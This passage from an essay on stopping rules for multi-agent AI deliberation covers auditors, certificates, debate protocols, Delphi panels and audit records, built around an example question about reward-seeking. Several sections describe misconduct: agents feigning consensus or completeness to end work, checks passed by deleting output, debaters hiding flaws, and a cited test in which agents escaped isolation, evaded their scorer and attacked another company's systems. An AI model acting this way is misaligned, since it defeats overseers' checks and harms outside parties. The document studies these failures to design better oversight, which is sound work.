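The working agent both writes the conditions and judges whether it has met them, so it can set itself an easy target. Some conditions may be impossible to meet on an open question, so the list should let the agent stop after a proper search finds nothing.

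### Treating a stop as a proposal

In *Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the searching agent can propose to stop, but an auditor makes the final decision to accept or refuse. A third component maintains the file of saved evidence. All three run on the same model.

The auditor tests a proposal by trying to write the answer from the saved evidence. It checks whether anything is missing, whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the pieces fit together. If the attempt fails, the auditor names the gap, and the searching agent must then change direction. The harness also requires the agent to review its evidence after five searches in a row and ends the process after 40 turns.

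On BrowseComp-Plus, the system's final evidence contained 57.8% of the relevant documents, compared with 52.1% without the auditor. A single agent told to play all three roles reached 55.4%, so the auditor's benefit may come more from making the check explicit than from giving it to a separate agent.

Most refusals produced no new evidence. In 1,277 cases, the search had already found every document that directly supported the answer, though the agent may not have saved them all. In another 1,667, at least one was missing, and further searching found a missing document in 347 of them, about a fifth. If a refusal leads to $50 of extra searching with a one-in-five chance of success, the missing evidence must be worth at least $250 to justify the search. Every benchmark question had evidence to find, but an open question may have none, so an auditor for open questions must be able to accept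 a deferral as well as an answer.

### How to test the proposal

Telling an agent that it has not finished is a wasteful way to check its work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models on two benchmarks. Rejecting an agent's claim that it had finished and telling it to continue raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, at 1.48 to 1.76 times the original cost. A separate critic that ran its own tests raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, at no more than 1.25 times the original cost.

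In one case, the critic tested a search pattern on a line with the date before the IP address and found that the pattern missed it. The agent could repair this fault. Research agents often have no such test to run, but a refusal that names a missing comparison should still help them more than an instruction to keep working.

A judge that only reads the record can let an agent stop too early or delay one that should stop. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested this on invented data tasks, starting some runs with incomplete evidence and others with everything the agent needed. A critic model with access to the full record allowed 18 of 66 premature stops and delayed 21 of 66 runs that were ready to finish.

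Liu's alternative is a certificate that links each claim in the answer to its supporting records and the calculation behind it. A program checks that the records exist and cover the right subject and period, then repeats the calculation. This check allowed no premature stops and delayed none of the complete runs. The method suited these tasks because Liu could list the required claims and permitted calculations in advance. A certificate shows that the records support a claim, but the records may be wrong.

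Programs can also approve bad work without anyone noticing. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found 47 faulty checks in their own published catalogue. Some passed when there was nothing to check, so an agent could finish a task by deleting its output. A rule that ends a debate when the ledger contains no live objections has the same weakness, because an empty ledger satisfies it.

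After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged outputs passed. But when they introduced new kinds of damage, 23.3% passed. If three bad proposals each independently had that chance of passing, at least one would pass 55% of the time. This is the problem of repeated looks again, and a good reason to limit how many times agents may propose a stop.

Requiring both a program and a judge model to approve a stop can't increase wrong approvals, but it can increase wrong refusals. If Liu's critic could have overruled the certificate program, it would have delayed about a third of the runs that were ready to finish. For most stops, the judge should check only what a program can't, such as whether a passage supports a claim.

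Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already offers a separate judge. A user sets a goal, and after each turn a small, fresh model classifies the goal as met, not yet met or impossible. The judge runs no commands, so it relies on what the working agent has shown in the conversation. A user can include "stop after 20 turns" in the goal, but the judge assesses that limit from the conversation too. A designer who needs a firm cap should have the harness count the turns.

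### What to leave to a person

A person may know things about the decision that aren't in the transcript, such as how much a delay would harm the developer. But someone asked to approve every stop can start approving out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not show that users approve dangerous ones. Still, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

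The developer should therefore name a few exceptions that a person must decide. These could include spending above a set amount, changing the question, and a disagreement between the agents and the auditor that continues after a second proposal. The person should also be able to halt the work at any time.

### Dividing the authority in the reward-seeking case

A design that combines these parts lets the working agents propose an answer, a declared disagreement or a deferral, but doesn't let them end the work themselves. A program and an auditor test the proposal. The harness enforces a minimum and a maximum amount of deliberation, and the developer decides the named exceptions.

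The minimum should specify useful work, because agents can fill a required number of rounds with repetition. For the reward-seeking question, the minimum could be an independent first answer from each of the five agents and a search for evidence against the leading view. The maximum could be 60 searches and three proposals. If a refusal can reopen earlier steps, the maximum should include the repeated work too. For example, five steps with three attempts each allow 15 attempts, and two reopenings of the whole plan raise the limit to 45. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a bound holds if the limit on reopenings covers the whole project. With a separate limit for each step, two steps could reopen each other forever.

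Before the search, the developer also sets the conditions for each way it can end. The agents can answer "yes" or "no" only if they have a comparison of more and less varied training of equal length. They can defer only if they have recorded searches for that comparison in several directions and proposed an experiment that could supply it.

Suppose all five agents agree on "yes" after 20 searches and propose to stop. They cite the growing reward-seeking gap in o3, and the program confirms the source and the figures. The auditor then tries to write the answer from the ledger but finds no support for the claim about variety, because the o3 comparison does not separate variety from length. The harness rejects the proposal, sends the agents a description of the missing evidence, and blocks further proposals to stop until they have tried a new direction.

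The agents search for comparisons of task mixes, then for models that "game their tests". The harness closes each direction after five useless results in a row, or sooner if novelty signals show that the results are repeating. The agents now propose a deferral: "Unresolved; compare one task family with ten at equal training length, for $6,000." The auditor finds support for this report in the ledger and accepts it. If the auditor had demanded the missing comparison again, the disagreement would have gone to the developer, and the agents would not have had to search for a document that may not exist.

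The harness may spend only $1,000 without permission, so the experiment needs the developer's approval. The one-page request contains the proposed experiment, its price, the refused "yes" and the reason for the refusal. The harness keeps the full record for later review. The developer still thinks there is a 50% chance of reward-seeking. Under the earlier assumptions, an experiment that gives the right verdict nine times out of ten is worth $10,000, so the developer should approve it. If the harness had accepted the first "yes", the developer would have built the $40,000 tests without running the experiment. Refusing to stop there was therefore worth $4,000 on average, minus the cost of the extra searches and checks.

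## Which stopping rules a human can audit

The developer did not watch the agents search and has a one-page request for a $6,000 experiment. Before paying for the experiment, the developer may want an auditor to check whether the agents were right to defer. The auditor could be a colleague, an outside evaluator or a regulator, and will rarely have time to repeat the agents' work. How much a short check can establish depends largely on the stopping rule.

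### Five tests of a stopping rule

A rule is fully auditable if it passes five tests:

1. Someone fixed the rule before the work began.
2. The harness logged everything the rule used.
3. The auditor can recompute the decision to stop from the log.
4. The auditor can estimate how often the rule stops too early.
5. A person can understand why the rule ended this particular case.

The rule should be fixed in advance, because anyone who picks a threshold after seeing a debate can justify stopping it anywhere. Keeping a dated copy that the agents cannot change is enough to fix it. Recomputing a stop is harder. With Morandi's rule, anyone who has the logged consensus scores and the two curves can redo the sum, but the judge model that produced the scores might give different ones if the auditor asked again.

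The table scores eight kinds of stopping rule for use on an open question. A rule gets "partly" for recomputation if the auditor has to accept a model's judgement at any step.

| Rule | Fixed before | Logged | Recomputable | Error rate | Understandable | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It needs only a count |
| Vote on first answers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Someone must decide which free-form answers are the same |
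| Sequential test | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | A judge supplies the scores, and few people can read a sum of log ratios |
| Stability test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | A small distance between drafts can hide a reversed conclusion |
| Trained moderator | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Its weights give no reason, and a second run may differ |
| Coverage list | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Further work on the same list cannot reveal a missing criterion |
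| Value-of-information estimate | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | A model guesses the probabilities during the work, and few cases are comparable |
| Agents' own word | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | The agents' standard for "finished" can shift from case to case |

The tests measure only whether a person can check a rule. A cap passes all of them, but so would "always stop after one round", so a designer should use them to choose among rules that already work. Putting a rule that is hard to audit inside one that is easy to audit can also help. If a trained moderator only proposes stops, while the harness logs each proposal and enforces a minimum and maximum length, the auditor can see how much depended on the moderator.

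Value-of-information estimates rest on guesses, but an auditor can change a guess and see how the estimate changes. The $10,000 value of the proposed experiment assumes that its verdict is right 90% of the time. At 86%, the experiment is worth exactly its price, and at 80% it is worth nothing. An auditor who knows the field may be able to judge, without reading the transcript, whether 90% is realistic.

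The agents' own explanation for stopping is the easiest to read but the least dependable. In the debates Batra and colleagues studied, agents had often settled on an answer before writing any reasoning for it, and they may also decide to stop before writing their reasons.

Some rules come with a stated error rate whose components an auditor can check. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, the designer chooses β, the largest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. Two parts of β cover errors in the reliability estimate, and the remainder, α, sets the threshold. The system acts only when its lower bound on reliability reaches 1 − α. If β is 5% and the two allowances are 1% each, the bound must reach 97%. The guarantee holds only under assumptions about how past debates resemble the current one. An auditor can examine those assumptions,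 but on an open question there may be few past debates to check them against.

### What Delphi panels leave unreported

Human experts have used a similar procedure, the Delphi study, for decades. They answer a questionnaire, usually anonymously, then see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. They repeat this for several rounds, often until the panel reaches some level of agreement. Medical researchers use the results to write treatment guidelines.

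Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 Delphi studies published between January 2018 and April 2021. In 46%, the criterion for ending the study was unclear or missing. Another 30% ended after a set number of rounds, 23% on reaching consensus and 9% when judgements were stable; some used more than one criterion. Only 36% of the studies stated that they had defined consensus in advance.

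These were also the better-reported studies. The reviewers left out 194 others because they could not tell how the researchers determined consensus, or whether the work was a Delphi study. Reporting may have improved since. *Applying the Delphi Method*, a newer review of healthcare studies, found that most used two or three rounds set in advance, though it still found gaps in how researchers reported choosing their panels.

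The result can depend on how consensus is defined. Among the 287 studies, the required level of agreement ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. Researchers also differed on whether "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as the same answer. A harness that groups free-form answers also needs a rule for which answers count as the same.

A panel can reach consensus without anyone changing their mind if dissenters drop out. Among panels that did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer experts than the first. Suppose 14 of 20 experts agree (70%), and four of the six dissenters then leave. Agreement rises to 14 of 16 (88%) and passes a threshold of 80%. An agent that crashes or runs out of tokens could have the same effect, so the harness should log how many agents took part in each round and keep counting any missing agent's last position.

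Agreement can also be temporary. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* follows one item through three rounds, in which 82%, 100% and then 92% of the panel agreed or strongly agreed. A rule that waited for unanimity would have stopped after the second round. The later drop is probably due to a single expert with no opinion. That expert may have been a new participant rather than someone who changed their mind, since the percentages suggest that the panel's size varied slightly.

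Delphi researchers often remove an item from the questionnaire once it reaches consensus. Schifano and Niederberger point out that this makes it impossible to check whether the judgement was stable. Every stopping rule for a debate has the same problem, because nobody can see whether the agents would have changed their answer in later rounds.

### A standard record for the decision to stop

AI debates have similar gaps. *RAudit* (2026) argues that earlier debate systems lack principled stopping criteria. It offers an independent evaluator and a proof that its own process terminates, but termination alone is a weak guarantee because any cap on a debate's length ensures it.

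*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, July 2026) proposed a standard record for reasoning by AI agents. The record holds the claim and its type, the premises and evidence, the objections and their outcomes, the verdict and the version of the rules that produced it, whatever is still missing, and the cost. Nobody can edit a stored record, so corrections go in as new revisions. The central requirement is that no lasting change, such as approving a plan, may happen without a record.

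A deliberation ends under one of four conditions:

- Qualified proposal: the claim has audited support, and no serious objection is unresolved.
- Rejection: the claim fails one of the checks, for example because its premises lack support.
- Deferral: the work has exposed a gap that the available information cannot fill.
- Diminishing returns: further exchange yields little new evidence or repeats old arguments.

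The list leaves out agreement among agents because they can share a mistake. A deferral has to name the missing evidence that would most reduce the uncertainty. The system that reads the record determines how it is used, so a cautious developer could still choose not to act on a claim that passed. An incomplete record must never count as acceptance.

The paper also states that if all the evidence is observational and the claim is causal, no amount of debate can justify a firmer conclusion than the evidence and the stated assumptions allow. Suppose researchers survey 100 published models, 50 with varied training and 50 with narrow training, and find that 30 of the first group and 10 of the second seek reward. Nobody knows what the narrowly trained models would have done with varied training, so if all 100 had received it, anywhere from 30 to 80 might seek reward. Likewise, if all 100 had received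 narrow training, the range would be 10 to 60. The effect of variety could therefore be anything from 30 fewer reward-seeking models to 70 more. The agents can narrow this range by agreeing on an assumption about why developers chose varied or narrow training, or by running an experiment.

TRACE has not been tested empirically. Its main example, a flood rescue, is an illustration, and Chang and Chang leave the planned experiment for future work. In most systems a model would fill in the record, including which objections are serious. The record would set out that model's judgements clearly, but an auditor would still need to check some of them. TRACE's conditions would score much like a coverage list in the table above.

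### Running stopped cases further

A continuation audit directly checks whether a rule stops deliberation too early. The harness continues a random sample of stopped cases for, say, five more rounds and records how many results change. The user still receives the original result on time.

Suppose the harness runs 300 stopped cases further and none changes. If the true rate of change were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. When no cases change, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so for 30 cases it is about 10%. If 3 of the 300 cases change, the bound is about 2.6%.

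The bound helps show whether the rule stops too early, taking into account the cost of continuing. If a changed result is worth $20,000 on average and at most 1% of results would change, stopping loses at most about $200 per case. If five more rounds would cost more than that, the rule is not stopping too early on average.

For the figure to mean anything, the designer has to define a change before looking at the results, for example as a reversed answer or a deferral that becomes an answer. The harness must choose the sample at random, because an auditor who picks suspicious cases will find too many changes and one who picks easy cases will find too few. The agents should not know that a round is part of an audit. The bound describes stops in general, for questions like those in the sample, so a developer with a single question about reward-seeking needs a record from other research questions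 that the same harness has handled.

A change can make the majority's answer worse. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) sorts debates by whether the majority stays right, goes from right to wrong (a collapse), goes from wrong to right (a correction), or stays wrong. Without an answer key, a continuation audit can't distinguish collapses from corrections, because both appear only as changes. More seriously, it also can't distinguish a group that stays right from one that stays wrong.

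Suppose the agents share a misconception in 60 of the 300 cases that no amount of discussion would remove. The audit finds no changes and reports an upper bound of 1%, even though 20% of the answers are wrong. The bound is correct, but it covers only answers that more of the same debate would have changed.

To find other errors, the harness has to continue some cases differently, perhaps with another model, a new search engine or an hour of an expert's time. These continuations take more resources, so fewer can be run. If 50 such cases produce no changes, the upper bound on the rate of changes is about 6%. This bound is looser than the one from cases continued in the usual way, but it measures something more useful, and an auditor should want both.

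### Ending at a claim a person can check

A designer can make a debate end with something a person can verify, instead of auditing it afterwards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such debates in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents argue for opposing answers, a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner earns a reward.

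"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the human's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it believes nothing it could add would change the human's mind, not when the human feels able to judge. The human might have thought Bali was obviously right after Bob proposed it, and then that Alaska was after Alice's reply.

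The debate can stay short because each side attacks only the weakest point of the other's argument. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million. She also has to say how many are below half a million, and Bob points to the half where her count is wrong. After about 20 steps like this, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

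*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, that takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a question that a computation can settle, so it shows what is possible in principle.

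Evidence from human judges is encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief, which helps to explain the low initial accuracy.

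With two options, 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debates ended after three turns per side, whether or not they had reached a claim the judge could check, so they do not test the ending Irving and colleagues intended. They do show that reading a debate is a poor substitute for checking a claim. Debate did not consistently improve the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

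For the reward-seeking question, the harness could assign one agent to challenge the proposed "yes" by raising the objection about training length. If the defender replied that the researchers had held the length constant, the auditor could check this by reading one page of the study.

### When nobody can locate the flaw

This approach fails if a dishonest agent can spread a flaw over so many steps that its opponent cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that a factor exists, but finding it would take more computing power than anyone has. If Alice makes ten claims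 at each level and only one is false, Bob has a 10% chance of picking the right one. After three levels his chance is 0.1%, so he almost always loses even though both agents know that the argument is wrong.

The same difficulty arose in earlier experiments with human debaters, even without any such design. It matters to an auditor because "no unresolved objections" is a common stopping condition, and an argument can meet it just by being too long to search for flaws. An argument with 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, has a 37% chance of being right throughout.

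In the proposed solution, Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice must pick a claim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low. Suppose she makes ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but still says the argument fails because one of the ten is false. The claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim in the same way, his next error is about one point. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's errors, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

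Because of this protection, Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, which means that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, and Bob can defeat it by expressing slight doubt about every step, even if they are all correct.

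Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake because the judge can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones. The result is only a theorem, however, and three of them later found an error in the main proof of an earlier version, which they corrected by changing the definition of stability. The guaranteed reward for an honest Alice also shrinks quickly. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of argument, it may be as low as 1/256 of the maximum, which is a weak training signal.

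When agents justify stopping with a long argument, an auditor can have another agent estimate the chance that each step is wrong. If the conclusion depends on every step and the combined chance of error is high, the harness should request independent evidence or accept a deferral, even if no one has found a specific flaw.

### Agents that learn what ends the work

If a certain signal ends the work, agents can end it by producing that signal. Schifano and Niederberger note that human experts in Delphi studies may take a similar shortcut, agreeing with the majority so that the study will finish. They also cite an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view when they learned that agreement was above 75%. Telling panelists how close they are to the stopping threshold can therefore help them reach it.

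AI agents may have stronger reasons to do the same. Suppose a developer trains its research agents with a reward for finished reports and a penalty for tokens. The agents can then earn more reward by agreeing early if a debate ends at unanimity, or by marking objections as answered if it ends when no objections remain. They could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well. In the running example, the agents might have the trait they are investigating.

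There is evidence that agents will try to evade the program that scores them and learn how it works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, then reached the open internet and tried to evade their automated scorer. Investigators concluded that the 700 agents that attacked another company's systems did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Nobody had asked these agents to deliberate, but a stopping rule is also a program, and deliberating agents may benefit from controlling its output.

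The best protection is to give agents no reward for ending the work. Where that isn't practical, the harness can hide the threshold from them, since the rule must be fixed in advance but only people need to know it. The harness can also prompt each agent for its view in a separate copy of the conversation, hidden from the others, and compare the answer with what the agent said in the debate. If the agents agree in the debate but split three to two in private, they have not reached a consensus.

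An auditor can test for feigned completeness by removing the one document that supports a key claim and checking whether the agents still report the claim as covered. If they do so in 10 of 50 trials, a full coverage list from the same agents deserves little trust. Continuation audits also help, as long as the agents gain nothing from finishing the extra rounds, because agents that agreed only to end the debate may then stop agreeing.

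### Whether the work has ended

A log entry that reads "stopped" shows that the harness ordered a stop, but searches may still be queued and a training experiment may still be running on a rented machine. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often a human decision controls what a system does.

Researchers ran public workflows from n8n, a task-automation platform, twice each, once with a person's approval and once with a rejection. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the protected action after the person had chosen "Reject". Three never checked the answer. The fourth followed the path for rejected requests but recorded the status as "Approved". All four had an approval step, so anyone who checked only that the step existed would have passed them.

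The most serious failures came from the software around the language models (the harness), not from the models. In 300 trials with three models, none carried out an action that the user had denied. (With 100 trials per model, the upper bound on each model's failure rate is 3.7% by the method that Deng and colleagues use.) In one framework, withdrawing an approved bank transfer did not cancel it, and the old order went through before the system read the new one. Another framework lost half of the approved actions in the tests when it resumed after a pause. An auditor should therefore also check that approved work took place. If the developer approves the $6,000 experiment and the harness loses the approval, the file will show a decision to gather evidence that nobody gathered.

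Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Agents debating training methods are probably not a high-risk system under the Act, but they might be part of one if they advised on hiring or credit.

Perez argues that provisions for stopping AI systems leave the hard questions open, including who may stop a system, on what evidence, and what counts as a safe state. In a survey of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when work may resume. Control over an AI agent is divided among several parties, so stopping it at one point can leave the activity running at another.

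These duties concern the power to interrupt, so a harness could satisfy them and still end every debate too soon. They do suggest what a designer should define in advance, such as a safe state. For the five research agents, this could mean that the harness has cancelled all queued searches, halted and saved any running experiment, preserved the ledger, and labeled unfinished drafts as unfinished. The log should include the time of the stop order, the time the last process ended, and any charges after that.

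### An audit record for the reward-seeking question

The record below covers the deferral that the auditor has to check. Its details are invented where the example had not already supplied them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does more varied training make a model seek reward more, at equal training length? |
| Decision | Start the training run as planned, or first build tests for $40,000 |
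| Rule | Version 3, saved before the first answer. At most 60 searches and three proposals to stop. "Yes" or "no" requires a comparison at equal length. Deferral requires recorded searches in several directions and a proposed experiment |
| First answers | Three "yes", two "no", before any exchange |
| First proposal | "Yes", from all five agents, after 20 searches. Refused: the o3 comparison does not separate variety from length |
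| Second proposal | Deferral, after 34 searches. Accepted: both conditions met |
| Reason for stopping | Two new search directions produced no comparison at equal length, and an experiment could supply one |
| Remaining disagreement | Four agents still lean towards "yes". One thinks the Olmo result counts against it |
| Sources not read | One training report behind a login |
| Next step | Compare one task family with ten, for $6,000. Worth $10,000 if the verdict is right 90% of the time, and less than its price below 86% |
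| Record of this rule | Of 300 earlier stops that ran further, 3 changed (upper bound 2.6%). Of 50 continued with another model and a new search, 4 changed |
| End of work | Stop ordered at 14:02, last process ended at 14:03, no later charges |
| Needs a person | Approval of the $6,000, and confirmation that the experiment has started |

An auditor with an hour could check the saved rule against the two proposals, open the o3 study to confirm the reason for the refusal, and try a search or two in a direction the agents did not take. The auditor could also spend a few minutes on the login-protected report, which might contain the missing comparison. Someone who has run such experiments should check the 90% figure. If that person thinks 80% is more realistic, the developer should keep the $6,000 and build the tests.
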